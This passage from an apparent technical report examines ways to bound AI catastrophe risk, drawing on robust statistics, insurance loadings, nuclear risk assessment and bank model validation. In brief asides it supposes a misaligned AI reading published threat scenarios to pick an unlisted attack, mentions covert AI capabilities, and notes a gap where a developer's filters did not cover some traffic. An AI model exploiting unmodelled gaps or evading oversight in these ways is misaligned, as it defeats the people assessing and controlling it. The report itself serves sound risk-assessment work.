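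This problem appears only when catastrophes differ in their losses, and the yes-or-no version of the example treats them all as the same outcome. Suppose that a catastrophe caused by a malicious group would kill 10,000 people, and that the reference model predicts an average of 10 deaths a year from such attacks. Suppose also that a long power grid failure would kill a million people and has a yearly probability of 0.002, but the reference model doesn't include it. The true average is then 2,010 deaths a year. With $\eta = 0.1$, the worst case is only about 375 deaths a year. A larger $\eta$ raises this figure by making group attacks more likely, up to 10,000 deaths a year, but the adversary can't give a grid failure any probability. An analyst who used this worst case to find the model's weakest point would conclude that the developer needs better safeguards against malicious groups.

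A related problem arises when the developer claims that its safeguards are perfect and sets the reference estimate of the listed risk to zero. The worst case then drops to zero as well, so the method gives the least protection against the most overconfident claim. When the estimate is tiny but above zero, the worst case stays much higher than the estimate, which is sensible because such an estimate deserves little trust. With $\eta = 0.01$, cutting the estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the worst case from 0.0082 to 0.0016, and at one in a billion it is still 0.0008.

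Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge the objection but reply that in practice an analyst can extend the set with distributions that give nearly the same expected losses, which hardly changes the result. This is reasonable in finance, where the missing outcome may be a share price between two prices already in the model. It doesn't help with a missing pathway whose losses are far larger than any in the model.

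*Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) points out that some other divergences do allow new outcomes. One is relative entropy with the two distributions swapped, $D(P\|Q)$. If the adversary moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to an outcome that $P$ excludes, the divergence is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, so a limit of 0.01 allows a share of about 1%. The divergence is the same whether the new outcome is a grid failure or an invasion from space, so the adversary will choose whichever outcome has the largest loss. The bound then depends on how bad an outcome the analyst is willing to imagine.

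### When the bound is infinite

The one-variable formula contains $E_P[e^{\theta V}]$, the average of an exponential function of the loss. If very large losses are not rare enough, this average is infinite for every positive $\theta$. Breuer and Csiszár prove that the worst case is then infinite at any radius above zero.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of a loss greater than $L$ is $1/L^2$, in units where the smallest loss is 1. The average loss is then 2. If the adversary raises the chance of a loss above a million from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the average rises by at least 1,000, and the change uses a relative entropy of about 0.02. Raising the chance of a loss above a trillion from $10^{-24}$ to one in a million adds at least a million to the average and uses only 0.00004. The adversary can therefore increase the average loss more, with less relative entropy, by moving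 probability further into the tail.

Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so a bound on expected deaths is always finite. But the population size may largely determine that bound, even though population has nothing to do with AI capabilities or safeguards.

Glasserman and Xu's response is to replace relative entropy with *α-divergence*, which penalises large changes in the tail more heavily. With $m(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$, it is

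$$D_\alpha = \frac{1 - E_P[m^\alpha]}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

and it approaches relative entropy as $\alpha$ falls to 1. The adversary's weights now grow as a power of the loss instead of exponentially. With $\alpha = 2$ and a small enough $\eta$, the result is especially simple: the worst case is the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\eta}$ standard deviations. For the yes-or-no AI example with $\eta = 0.01$, this gives about 0.0055 instead of 0.0082, although the same $\eta$ doesn't represent the same amount of doubt on the two scales.

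The bound is finite only if the average of $V^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ is finite. For $\alpha = 2$, the loss must have finite variance. A higher $\alpha$ restricts the adversary more, so the bound can stay finite with heavier tails. The analyst therefore has to judge how heavy the true tail might be, which is often what they are unsure about.

One of Xu's results illustrates the danger. Xu simulated a portfolio whose returns follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's $t$ with four degrees of freedom) and used the squared return as the loss. The reference variance was 0.109, and the simulated worst case with $\alpha = 2$ and $\theta = 1$ was 0.607. But the fourth power of the return has an infinite average under this distribution, so the condition fails and the true bound is infinite. The simulation gave a finite number only because the average of ten million draws is always finite. An AI risk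 analyst who relies on simulation could make the same mistake without any warning from the software.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion about climate change in his 2009 "dismal theorem". He considered a society that is unsure how widely future outcomes could vary and has limited data to learn from. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a heavy-tailed distribution, even if the distribution for each spread is thin-tailed. Then, under a standard assumption about how much people value consumption when they are very poor, the expected benefit of saving an extra unit of consumption for the future is infinite. The one-variable formula fails for the same mathematical reason, since it also averages an exponential function over a heavy-tailed distribution.

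Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by assuming that consumption could not fall below a floor, and he showed that the answer depends heavily on where the floor is set. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that the theorem relies on extreme assumptions about the tail and the value of consumption near zero. Their objection is a good reason not to conclude that society should spend everything on preventing one catastrophe. But Weitzman's narrower point also applies to AI. When the tail of the loss distribution determines the answer, a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on an assumption that no data can check.

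### Moving probability to new outcomes

*Wasserstein distance* deals with missing outcomes differently. It treats probability like a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into another. The analyst first chooses a cost $c(x,y)$ for moving one unit of probability from scenario $x$ to scenario $y$. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other:

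$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi} E_\pi[c(x,y)],$$

where $\pi$ is a plan for which probability goes where. Since the cost depends on how far apart the scenarios are, and not on the ratio of their probabilities, the adversary can move probability to an outcome that $P$ rules out.

The worst case within a distance $\delta$ again reduces to a search over one number:

$$\max_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\delta} E_Q[V] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\delta + E_P\Big[\sup_y \big(V(y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)\big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

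For each scenario $x$, the adversary looks for the scenario $y$ that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for moving from $x$ to $y$. The penalty is $\lambda$ per unit of movement.

Suppose the AI example has three possible outcomes for a year: nothing happens, a malicious group causes a catastrophe, or the power grid fails. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.999, 0.001 and 0. Both disasters count as a loss of 1, and turning an uneventful year into a grid failure is the cheapest way to add a disaster, at a cost of $c$. With a budget of $\delta$, the adversary can move a share $\delta/c$ of the probability, so the worst case is

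$$0.001 + \frac{\delta}{c}.$$

If $\delta = 0.002$ and $c = 1$, this gives 0.003, the true total in the example. With the same $\delta$, it gives 0.021 if $c = 0.1$ and 0.0012 if $c = 10$, so the answer depends heavily on how far an uneventful year is from a grid failure.

In finance, the analyst can often defend a choice of cost because prices share a scale. A share price of 95 is closer to 100 than a price of 50 is. AI threat models have no such scale. An analyst might count the barriers that would have to fail to turn an uneventful year into a disaster, but this requires knowing all the barriers and whether they fail together. Measuring the cost in deaths is no better. If moving to a scenario with one more death costs one unit, the worst case is the reference estimate plus $\delta$ deaths, so the analyst has assumed the answer by choosing $\delta$.

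With a Wasserstein set, the bound stays finite even when the reference distribution has a heavy tail, as long as the loss grows no faster than the cost of moving probability mass. If the loss grows faster, the bound can be infinite here too.

A Wasserstein set can include a scenario that is impossible under the reference model, but only if the scenario is on the analyst's list of possible outcomes. An analyst who hasn't thought of grid failures, for example, can't include them. Estimating how much weight to give missing pathways is a separate problem.

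### Reporting the breaking point

A developer that can't defend any particular $\eta$ can still report the $\eta$ at which its system would breach a risk limit. For a yes-or-no event with a reference probability $p$ and a limit $\ell$ above it, this is

$$\eta^* = \ell \log\frac{\ell}{p} + (1-\ell)\log\frac{1-\ell}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and a limit of 0.0015 a year, $\eta^*$ is about 0.0001. This is less than a tenth of the 0.0013 needed to allow for the missing power grid pathway, so a reviewer could see that the conclusion isn't robust to even that error. If the limit were 0.01, $\eta^*$ would be 0.014.

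For a single event, $\eta^*$ adds no information beyond a statement that the estimate could be too low by a factor of 1.5 or 10, and most readers would find the factor easier to understand. $\eta^*$ is more useful in models with many outcomes, where errors in several steps draw on the same budget and the worst case shows which assumption would fail first. It also helps readers avoid overinterpreting a small headline estimate. If the developer lowers $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million and the limit stays at 0.01, the safety margin appears to grow a thousandfold, but $\eta^*$ rises only about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.082.

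The developer would also have to publish what it counted as an outcome and which measured facts it held fixed, since both affect the result. Above all, it would have to list the outcomes to which its reference model assigns zero probability. If these include every catastrophe, no value of $\eta$ breaches the limit, and the system appears perfectly robust.

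## Allowing for pathways nobody has listed

An estimate that uses parameter ranges, rival threat models or ambiguity sets still gives zero probability to any pathway nobody has listed. It needs a separate term for those pathways. Anthropic added such a term to its equation and argued in Claim 7 that it was small.

More careful listing can shrink that term. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites advice that developers consult published catalogues of AI risks to reduce blind spots, along with that advice's warning that a catalogue can give a misleading sense of completeness. Statisticians, insurers and nuclear engineers have all tried to measure what a list leaves out, and a recent proposal for AI borrows from the insurers.

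### Counting the types seen only once

The statistical method comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 for problems such as estimating how many species a naturalist has yet to catch. Suppose an analyst sorts $N$ events into types, and $n_1$ of the types have occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event is of a new type is

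$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

To see why, suppose that one of the events, picked at random, had happened last. It would have been new only if no other event shared its type, which is true of $n_1$ of the $N$ events. More formally, if type $j$ has probability $p_j$, the chance that event $N+1$ is of a new type is on average $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^N$. The expected number of types seen exactly once among $N+1$ events is $N+1$ times this sum, so dividing that number by $N+1$ gives the chance.

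If an analyst has records of 200 AI incidents, and 30 types of incident appear only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of an unrecorded type is $30/200$, or 15%. If another 15 types appear exactly twice, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

The larger problem is that AI incidents are not independent draws from a fixed population. Suppose 101 of the 200 incidents involve one trick that users copied from each other. Counting these as a single event leaves 100 events, 31 of them the only one of their type, and the estimate roughly doubles to 31%. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides incidents into types, since merging the 30 rare types into broader ones could eliminate most of them.

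The records are also a biased sample. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract the most public attention over the most likely or most severe ones. If people report the first case of something and ignore the next ten, the database will contain too many types seen only once, and the estimated chance of a new type will be too high. Attackers bias the estimate the other way. When a developer blocks the methods it knows about, attackers have a reason to look for ones it doesn't, so the next incident is more likely to be new than past incidents suggest.

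Even a perfect estimate would not give the risk of catastrophe, because most new types of incident are minor. Suppose the 200 incidents happened over ten years. That is 20 a year, and 15% of them would be three of a new type each year. If one in a thousand of those three were catastrophic, the risk would be 0.003 a year, and if one in 100,000 were, it would be 0.00003. The records can't show which share is closer to the truth. None of the 200 incidents was a catastrophe, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that rules out only shares above about 1.5%. A share of 1.5% would mean 0.045 catastrophes a year.

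A related method could estimate how many pathways a search has missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 8 pathways and the other lists 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 8, so it seems to find about five-eighths of all pathways. Its 10 would then come from a total of about 16. Together the teams listed 13, so about 3 would be missing. People with similar training tend to think of the same pathways, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even so, if the lists barely overlapped, neither team could argue that its own was nearly complete.

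### What insurers add for missing perils

Insurers that cover natural catastrophes usually buy models from specialist vendors. The models simulate thousands of possible years of storms, earthquakes and other *perils* (causes of loss). Since the models leave some perils out, insurers add a percentage, called a *loading*, to the result.

Large property and casualty insurers regulated by the Bermuda Monetary Authority add a percentage loading to their probable maximum loss, which the regulator defines as the average loss in the worst 1% of years. A 5% loading turns a loss of $100 into $105. The average loading rose from 6.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, according to the regulator's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025). The regulator attributes the increase to rising claims costs and to more frequent and severe catastrophes, including some perils that the models may not yet fully capture.

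Only part of the 11.9% loading is for missing perils. The rest covers errors in the modeled perils, the insurer's own view of the risk, and deliberate caution. Insurers use different loadings for different regions and perils. In 2024, about 42% of insurers determined the loading analytically, and the others estimated it.

The 2011 floods in Thailand show how much insurers can lose to a hazard missing from their models. Latchman (2014), writing for the model vendor AIR Worldwide, notes that no commercial model for Thai floods existed at the time. The insurance market Lloyd's made a preliminary estimate of $2.2 billion for its own net claims, which made the floods its third-largest catastrophe loss in 324 years. The whole industry lost between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Lloyd’s records third largest catastrophe loss from Thai floods* (2012).

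Insurers could have imagined the 2011 floods in Thailand. An expert quoted in Insurance Journal (2012) said that the country had had no major flood loss before then to attract their attention, although its economy had changed and the rain in the north was only slightly heavier than the previous maximum. "We were simply fooled by historical experience," he said. One firm planned to release a flood model in November 2012, the year after the floods.

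A percentage loading is badly suited to this kind of omission. Adding 12% to a modelled Thai flood loss of zero gives zero. If the insurer adds 12% to its total, the allowance grows with the losses it has modelled, so an insurer that covers many houses in Florida makes a large allowance, while one that covers many factories in Thailand may make a small one. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority requires insurers to allow for "events not in data" when they calculate what they will owe, and does not accept a simple percentage uplift without justification. It avoids the common term "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being extreme or rare.

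Latchman describes the alternatives in a 2014 guide from the Association of British Insurers, which 35 specialists wrote after the losses of 2010 and 2011. They are expert judgement, statistical analysis, extending the use of existing catastrophe models, and geospatial methods, such as laying a flood map over the insurer's properties. (AIR helped to write the guide and sells software for the last of these.)

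The geospatial method works because an insurer knows what it has insured, even when it doesn't know what might go wrong. A list of insured factories on a Thai flood plain would have shown how much an insurer stood to lose in one place. In Bermuda, vendor models could handle 88% of the catastrophe exposure in 2024, and insurers used their own models to bring the modelled share to 99%. They therefore know roughly how much exposure they haven't modelled.

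AI developers have no such percentage, and in the invented example the average Bermuda loading would raise the headline estimate only from 0.001 to about 0.0011 a year, while the missing power grid pathway raises it to 0.003. But developers could copy the habit of starting from exposure. In the example, a list of every system the AI can change would have included the power grid's software before anyone had worked out how the AI might bring the grid down. A list of every channel through which people reach Anthropic's models would have included the contractor platforms where its filters did not run.

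### Predicted and observed core damage

Nuclear regulators classify missing pathways as *completeness uncertainty*. The NRC's guidance divides this into contributors to risk that analysts know about but did not model and contributors that nobody knows about. Analysts can address a known omission by extending the model or by showing that the omitted hazard would add little risk even on pessimistic assumptions, but they can do neither for an unknown one.

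The nuclear industry has enough operating experience to compare its accident predictions with what happened. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study, which examined two American plants, estimated one core melt for about every 20,000 years that a reactor runs. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the predicted rate implied about 0.7 core melts. There were five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

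| What counts as one event | Events | Ratio to the 1975 estimate | Chance of at least this many if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor | 5 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| Each accident | 3 | 4.1 | 3.7% |
| Each accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 2.8 | 16% |

The main dispute is over how to count accidents. Critics of nuclear risk assessment often count reactors. In 2012 Johannes Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four, leaving out Three Mile Island, where little radiation escaped. But three of the four were at Fukushima and were struck by the same tsunami, so they are not independent evidence, and the 0.1% in the table makes the case against the estimate look stronger than it is. The fourth, Chernobyl, was a Soviet design quite unlike the two plants in the study. Defenders also point out that operators improved their reactors after each accident,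 so the past average may overstate the risk of today's reactors.

Counting each accident as one event seems fairest, and by that count the estimate was probably too low. The evidence is far from conclusive, because with three events the 95% confidence interval runs from one in about 1,700 reactor-years to one in about 23,000, which barely includes the estimate.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from missing pathways. The 1975 study had considered the type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, which began with a small loss of coolant that operators made worse. Fukushima is a better example of incompleteness, since an analysis of two American plants could hardly cover a tsunami in Japan. Even so, the plant's owner had identified the hazard. It calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there, but did not build defences against one.

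Insurers had made the same omission. Their models of Japanese earthquakes were well established, but Latchman notes that none of the widely available ones included damage from an accompanying tsunami. The PRA now uses this example to explain that an insurer that buys an earthquake model has to make sure it also covers tsunamis. Omissions closely related to a well-studied hazard may be the easiest to find, because an analyst can go through the listed pathways and ask what else each event would cause.

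If an analyst used the nuclear ratios as a loading, the headline estimate in the AI example would rise from 0.001 to between 0.003 and 0.007 a year. That would cover the missing grid pathway, but only by coincidence, because there is no reason AI threat models should be incomplete to the same degree as a 1975 reactor study.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method is hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can break a power system into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. To make the search for such failures more systematic, the framework has assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors then estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as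 orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact figures. For the risks that remain unforeseen, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend "ample buffer", which is sensible but leaves the size of the buffer to the assessor.

### Imagining events and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking the term for unlisted pathways by writing scenarios and asking insurance underwriters to put numbers on them. The method is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

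Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined but that have not occurred, and those that nobody has imagined. A catastrophe can move from the third group to the second when someone imagines it, and from the second to the first if it happens, but never in the other direction.

In each round, an agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds these figures to the running total and publishes the result. The US Treasury already runs something similar for terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and insurers have to estimate their losses. Because the Treasury asks mainly how large the losses would be, its exercise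 is a good precedent for estimating severity but a weaker one for estimating frequency, which is probably harder to estimate for AI catastrophes.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If $N(t)$ catastrophes happen by time $t$ and the $i$-th causes a loss of $Z_i$, the total is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i.$$

This is a *compound-loss model*. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, each loss is a separate draw from one distribution with mean $\xi$, and the expected loss is therefore $\lambda\xi$ a year. Carpenter and colleagues estimate the total by adding the observed class ($O$) to the imagined class ($I$):

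$$\hat{\lambda}_O\hat{\xi}_O + \hat{\lambda}_I\hat{\xi}_I.$$

They compare this with an analyst who writes no scenarios and notices each imagined risk only with probability $\pi$. That analyst's estimate differs from theirs by

$$(\pi - 1)\,\hat{\lambda}_I\hat{\xi}_I,$$

which is negative unless $\pi = 1$. When $\pi = 0$, the analyst relies on history alone.

In the earlier version of the AI example that counts deaths, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year from attacks by malicious groups and 2,000 from grid failures. Neither has ever happened, so an analyst who relies on history expects no deaths, and one who notices half of the imagined risks expects 1,005 on average. If the scenario writers think of both pathways and the underwriters judge them correctly, the estimate is 2,010. If the writers miss grid failures, the estimate is 10, because the formula leaves out risks that nobody has imagined.

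Another weakness of the comparison is that the formula measures how far the history-only analyst is from the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose grid failures are ten times rarer than the underwriters believe. The true average is then 210 deaths a year, so the underwriters are 1,800 too high and the analyst who expects none is only 210 too low. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses, but assume that these errors average out to zero. In real insurance, claims eventually correct a biased estimate, but an imagined catastrophe produces no claims.

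### Why the writers don't set the odds

A vivid scenario can make a catastrophe seem likelier than it is. Carpenter and colleagues worry that one frightening story could push the total risk estimate past a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology. They therefore let writers imagine scenarios freely and have separate, sceptical underwriters judge how likely each one is.

This works only if the underwriters lower the frequency fast enough as the stories become more extreme. If the writers multiply the deaths in a scenario by ten, the underwriters have to cut its frequency to a tenth to keep its contribution to the total the same. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters can do this, and present no experiment to test it. Separating the two groups still seems worthwhile, because people who have spent weeks on a story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.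 But it won't help if both groups have read the same books and share the same fears.

Several other assumptions matter:

- Catastrophes arrive independently of each other, whereas real attacks often cluster after someone discovers a new method. Carpenter and colleagues think that their model can accommodate this.
- The average loss is finite, which excludes the heaviest tails.
- Writers may favour dramatic scenarios or ones that resemble past events, and may repeatedly miss the same things.
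- A misaligned AI might read the published scenarios and choose something that isn't in them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, at the cost of making it harder for people to learn from each other.

Carpenter and colleagues admit that people who have written many scenarios may underestimate how much they have still not imagined, while someone who has written none might assume it is a lot. The rule for when to stop has a similar problem. Another round is worthwhile if its expected benefits outweigh the effort it takes, but those benefits depend on how bad the next unimagined scenario is likely to be, which is the uncertainty the process was meant to reduce.

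The scenarios may be more valuable than the total, because a good one shows where somebody could have prevented the disaster. If an AI's faulty change brings down the grid in one scenario, for example, an obvious response is to require a person to approve such changes. That would be sensible whether the underwriters put the risk at 0.002 a year or 0.0002.

### What a number for unlisted pathways can mean

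The methods give different values for the unlisted term in the AI example. The average Bermuda loading gives 0.00012 a year, the nuclear ratios give about 0.002 to 0.006, and the Good-Turing estimate gives anything from 0.00003 to 0.045, depending on how often a new type of incident turns out to be catastrophic. The highest figure is 1,500 times the lowest, and there is no evidence about the AI system to justify choosing one over another.

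A number for unlisted pathways can still have a clear meaning if the developer says what it describes. It can estimate what a search missed, as in "two teams probably missed about three pathways", which another team could check. It can also describe a limit on exposure, because an AI that can't change any grid software can't bring down the grid by changing it, whatever the sequence of events. Or it can be a policy, like money that an insurer sets aside by rule without believing that it equals the missing risk. A developer should label a policy figure as one, since readers will otherwise add it to the calculated risk and treat the sum as an estimate. Leaving the number out of the total has the same effect as setting it to zero.

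When plausible values for the risk from unlisted pathways span several orders of magnitude, a description in words is usually more accurate than a number. In it, the developer would state which pathways the estimate covers, how it searched for others, which ones it discovered too late, and that the size of the remaining risk is unknown. A rating such as "very low" is not more accurate, because it is the same claim about size as a number, only less precise.

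## Backtests, capital buffers and model validation in banking

Insurers mostly choose their loadings by judgement, but bank regulators tie part of a bank's safety margin to its forecasting record, so nobody has to estimate in advance how likely the bank's risk model is to be wrong. If the model proves too optimistic, the bank must hold more *capital*, the money its owners lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

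### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small share of days. If $L$ is the loss in one day, the 99% VaR is the smallest amount $\ell$ for which

$$P(L > \ell) \le 0.01.$$

A trading desk with a 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so losses of $11 million and $1 billion each count as one such day.

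The Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors agree on international standards, lets banks use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how supervisors should check those models. Every quarter, the bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts the *exceptions*, the days on which it lost more than its VaR. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the chance of exactly $k$ exceptions is

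$$\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{250-k},$$

and the average number is 2.5.

The number of exceptions is hard to interpret because it depends partly on luck. An accurate model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as it should, still has four or fewer 43.9% of the time. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. The current multipliers come from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*.

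| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now amber) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A bank's required capital is roughly its risk figure multiplied by this number. In 1996 the risk figure was a ten-day VaR. Under the standard that the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) publishes, it is now *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. In both, the largest penalty, at ten exceptions, raises the multiplier by a third. The European Union has repeatedly postponed its version of the new rules, most recently to January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements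 for EU banks* (2026).

The Committee set the penalties to correct for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage rather than the intended 99%. In a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so a multiplier of 3 should rise by about 0.4.

In 1997, Gerhard Stahl offered a justification for the multiplier of 3. Suppose a bank knows only the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its daily results and that gains and losses are symmetric around zero. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of a loss above $k\sigma$ to $1/(2k^2)$, which is 1% when $k = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. A bank that assumed a normal distribution would have put its VaR at $2.33\sigma$, so the true figure could be up to 3.03 times as large. The multiplier thus covers the worst case in an ambiguity set of symmetric distributions with the right standard deviation. It doesn't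 cover a wrong standard deviation and, like an insurer's percentage loading, it adds nothing for a risk the model omits.

Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone could avoid the penalty only by showing that its model was sound. Banks must explain every exception in writing. A day with a missing VaR or profit figure counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by failing to record the figure.

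A newer test compares the daily profits and losses explained by a desk's risk model with those from the bank's full pricing systems. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.7, the desk is no longer allowed to use its model to set capital. The test can expose a missing risk factor before it causes a large loss.

### Deducting for disagreement between models

European banks also allow for errors in their estimates of what their holdings are worth today. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2016/101 requires them to calculate a *prudent value* for positions they carry at market value, and to deduct the difference from their capital. Part of the deduction is for model risk. Where possible, the bank values a position with several plausible models and finds the price at which it is 90% confident it could sell. This resembles Cont's measure, but uses the gap between the bank's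 own valuation and a cautious one instead of the whole range of the models' valuations.

Suppose a bank values a contract at €100 million and is 90% confident of getting at least €92 million, a gap of €8 million. Under the regulation's main method, the bank counts only half of each such gap when adding them up, because its models are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. It therefore deducts €4 million for this contract.

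The rule becomes erratic with only a few models. In the AI example, an analyst gave the defenders model a weight of 0.1, the reference model 0.7 and the many-attackers model 0.2. The first two weights add up to only 0.8, so the cautious estimate at 90% confidence is the many-attackers figure of 0.01 a year, and the adjustment is 0.009. If the analyst lowers the many-attackers weight to 0.09 and gives the difference to the reference model, the cautious estimate drops to 0.001 and the adjustment disappears. Halving the adjustment would also be hard to defend, because AI threat models often share assumptions and could all be wrong in the same direction.

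### Validation and effective challenge

A backtest can show that a model is wrong but often not why, and banks can't run one until the model has a track record. Banks therefore also have people examine the model itself. American regulators explained how to do this in SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

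Under the new guidance, reviewers validate a model by assessing its design and assumptions ("conceptual soundness"), comparing its output with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it as conditions change. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank needs the model sooner, sound practice is to limit its use or watch it more closely.

Both letters rely on *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A bank typically also keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to judge their risks individually and together. The Federal Reserve notes that several models can fail at once if they share the same assumptions, data or methods.

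The guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks on its own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adds that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

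That exclusion concerns AI tools inside banks, not models of AI catastrophe. More relevant here, the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic. The invented AI example only multiplies four numbers, so it would probably not count as a model, even though a wrong assumption about safeguards alone can make its answer five times too low.

### How these tools performed

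*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) compares forecasts from several standard value-at-risk (VaR) models run on the same market data, dividing the highest forecast by the lowest. The forecasts were close in calm periods but far apart in crises, so a bank's choice of model mattered most when it most needed a reliable number.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 showed the same weakness in the banks' own figures. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014) found that the VaR of large American banks was highly conservative before the crisis but had too many exceptions during it, and that these came in clusters. A long run in the green zone had therefore been poor evidence of how the models would perform when markets changed. The 1996 framework had warned that any VaR model can fail in this way, because all of them rely on past market behaviour.

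Some of the largest losses came from positions that added little to modelled risk. UBS wrote down $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. In its 2008 report to shareholders, the bank explained that it had bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses on some of its safest-looking mortgage securities. This seemed enough based on past prices, so the bank treated the securities as fully hedged and they added nothing to its VaR. No multiplier on VaR would have corrected this structural error. In 2009 the Basel Committee acknowledged that many banks' trading losses had far exceeded the minimum capital for market risk, and added a second VaR based on a year of severe stress.

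In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which was building up large bets on credit derivatives, exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. At the end of the month it switched to a new VaR model, and the figure fell from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's model reviewers had approved the change after only limited backtesting. According to JPMorgan's own investigation, staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion.

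Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, also responded to a warning from its model by revising the model. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that when the bank breached its own limit on interest-rate risk, it changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer could respond to an unwelcome risk estimate in the same way, particularly if it can adjust its threat model without outside approval.

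### What carries over to AI

A model inventory takes little effort and would carry over from banking almost unchanged. For each threat model, a developer would record its purpose, the decisions that depend on it, its main assumptions and who last checked them. The record should also show which assumptions several threat models share. In Anthropic's report, for example, much of the case depends on the claim that the AI models lack strong covert capabilities, and an inventory would make that dependence obvious.

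The banking practice of having independent experts challenge a model also suits AI risk, because an expert can criticise a chain of reasoning before any catastrophe has tested it. JPMorgan's case suggests that the developer should give reviewers enough time and let them block a model that isn't ready.

Penalties for past errors could work if regulators choose the errors carefully. An AI "exception" might be a safety assumption that turns out to be false, such as Anthropic's belief that its filters covered all its traffic. But a bank's accounts record trading losses automatically, whereas Anthropic had to discover the gap in its filters, so penalizing every discovery would discourage developers from looking. A better design could borrow from Basel's rule on missing data and count each month in which a channel has no working filter or no logs as an exception, even without proof of misuse. A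 developer that found and reported the gap itself could receive a smaller penalty.

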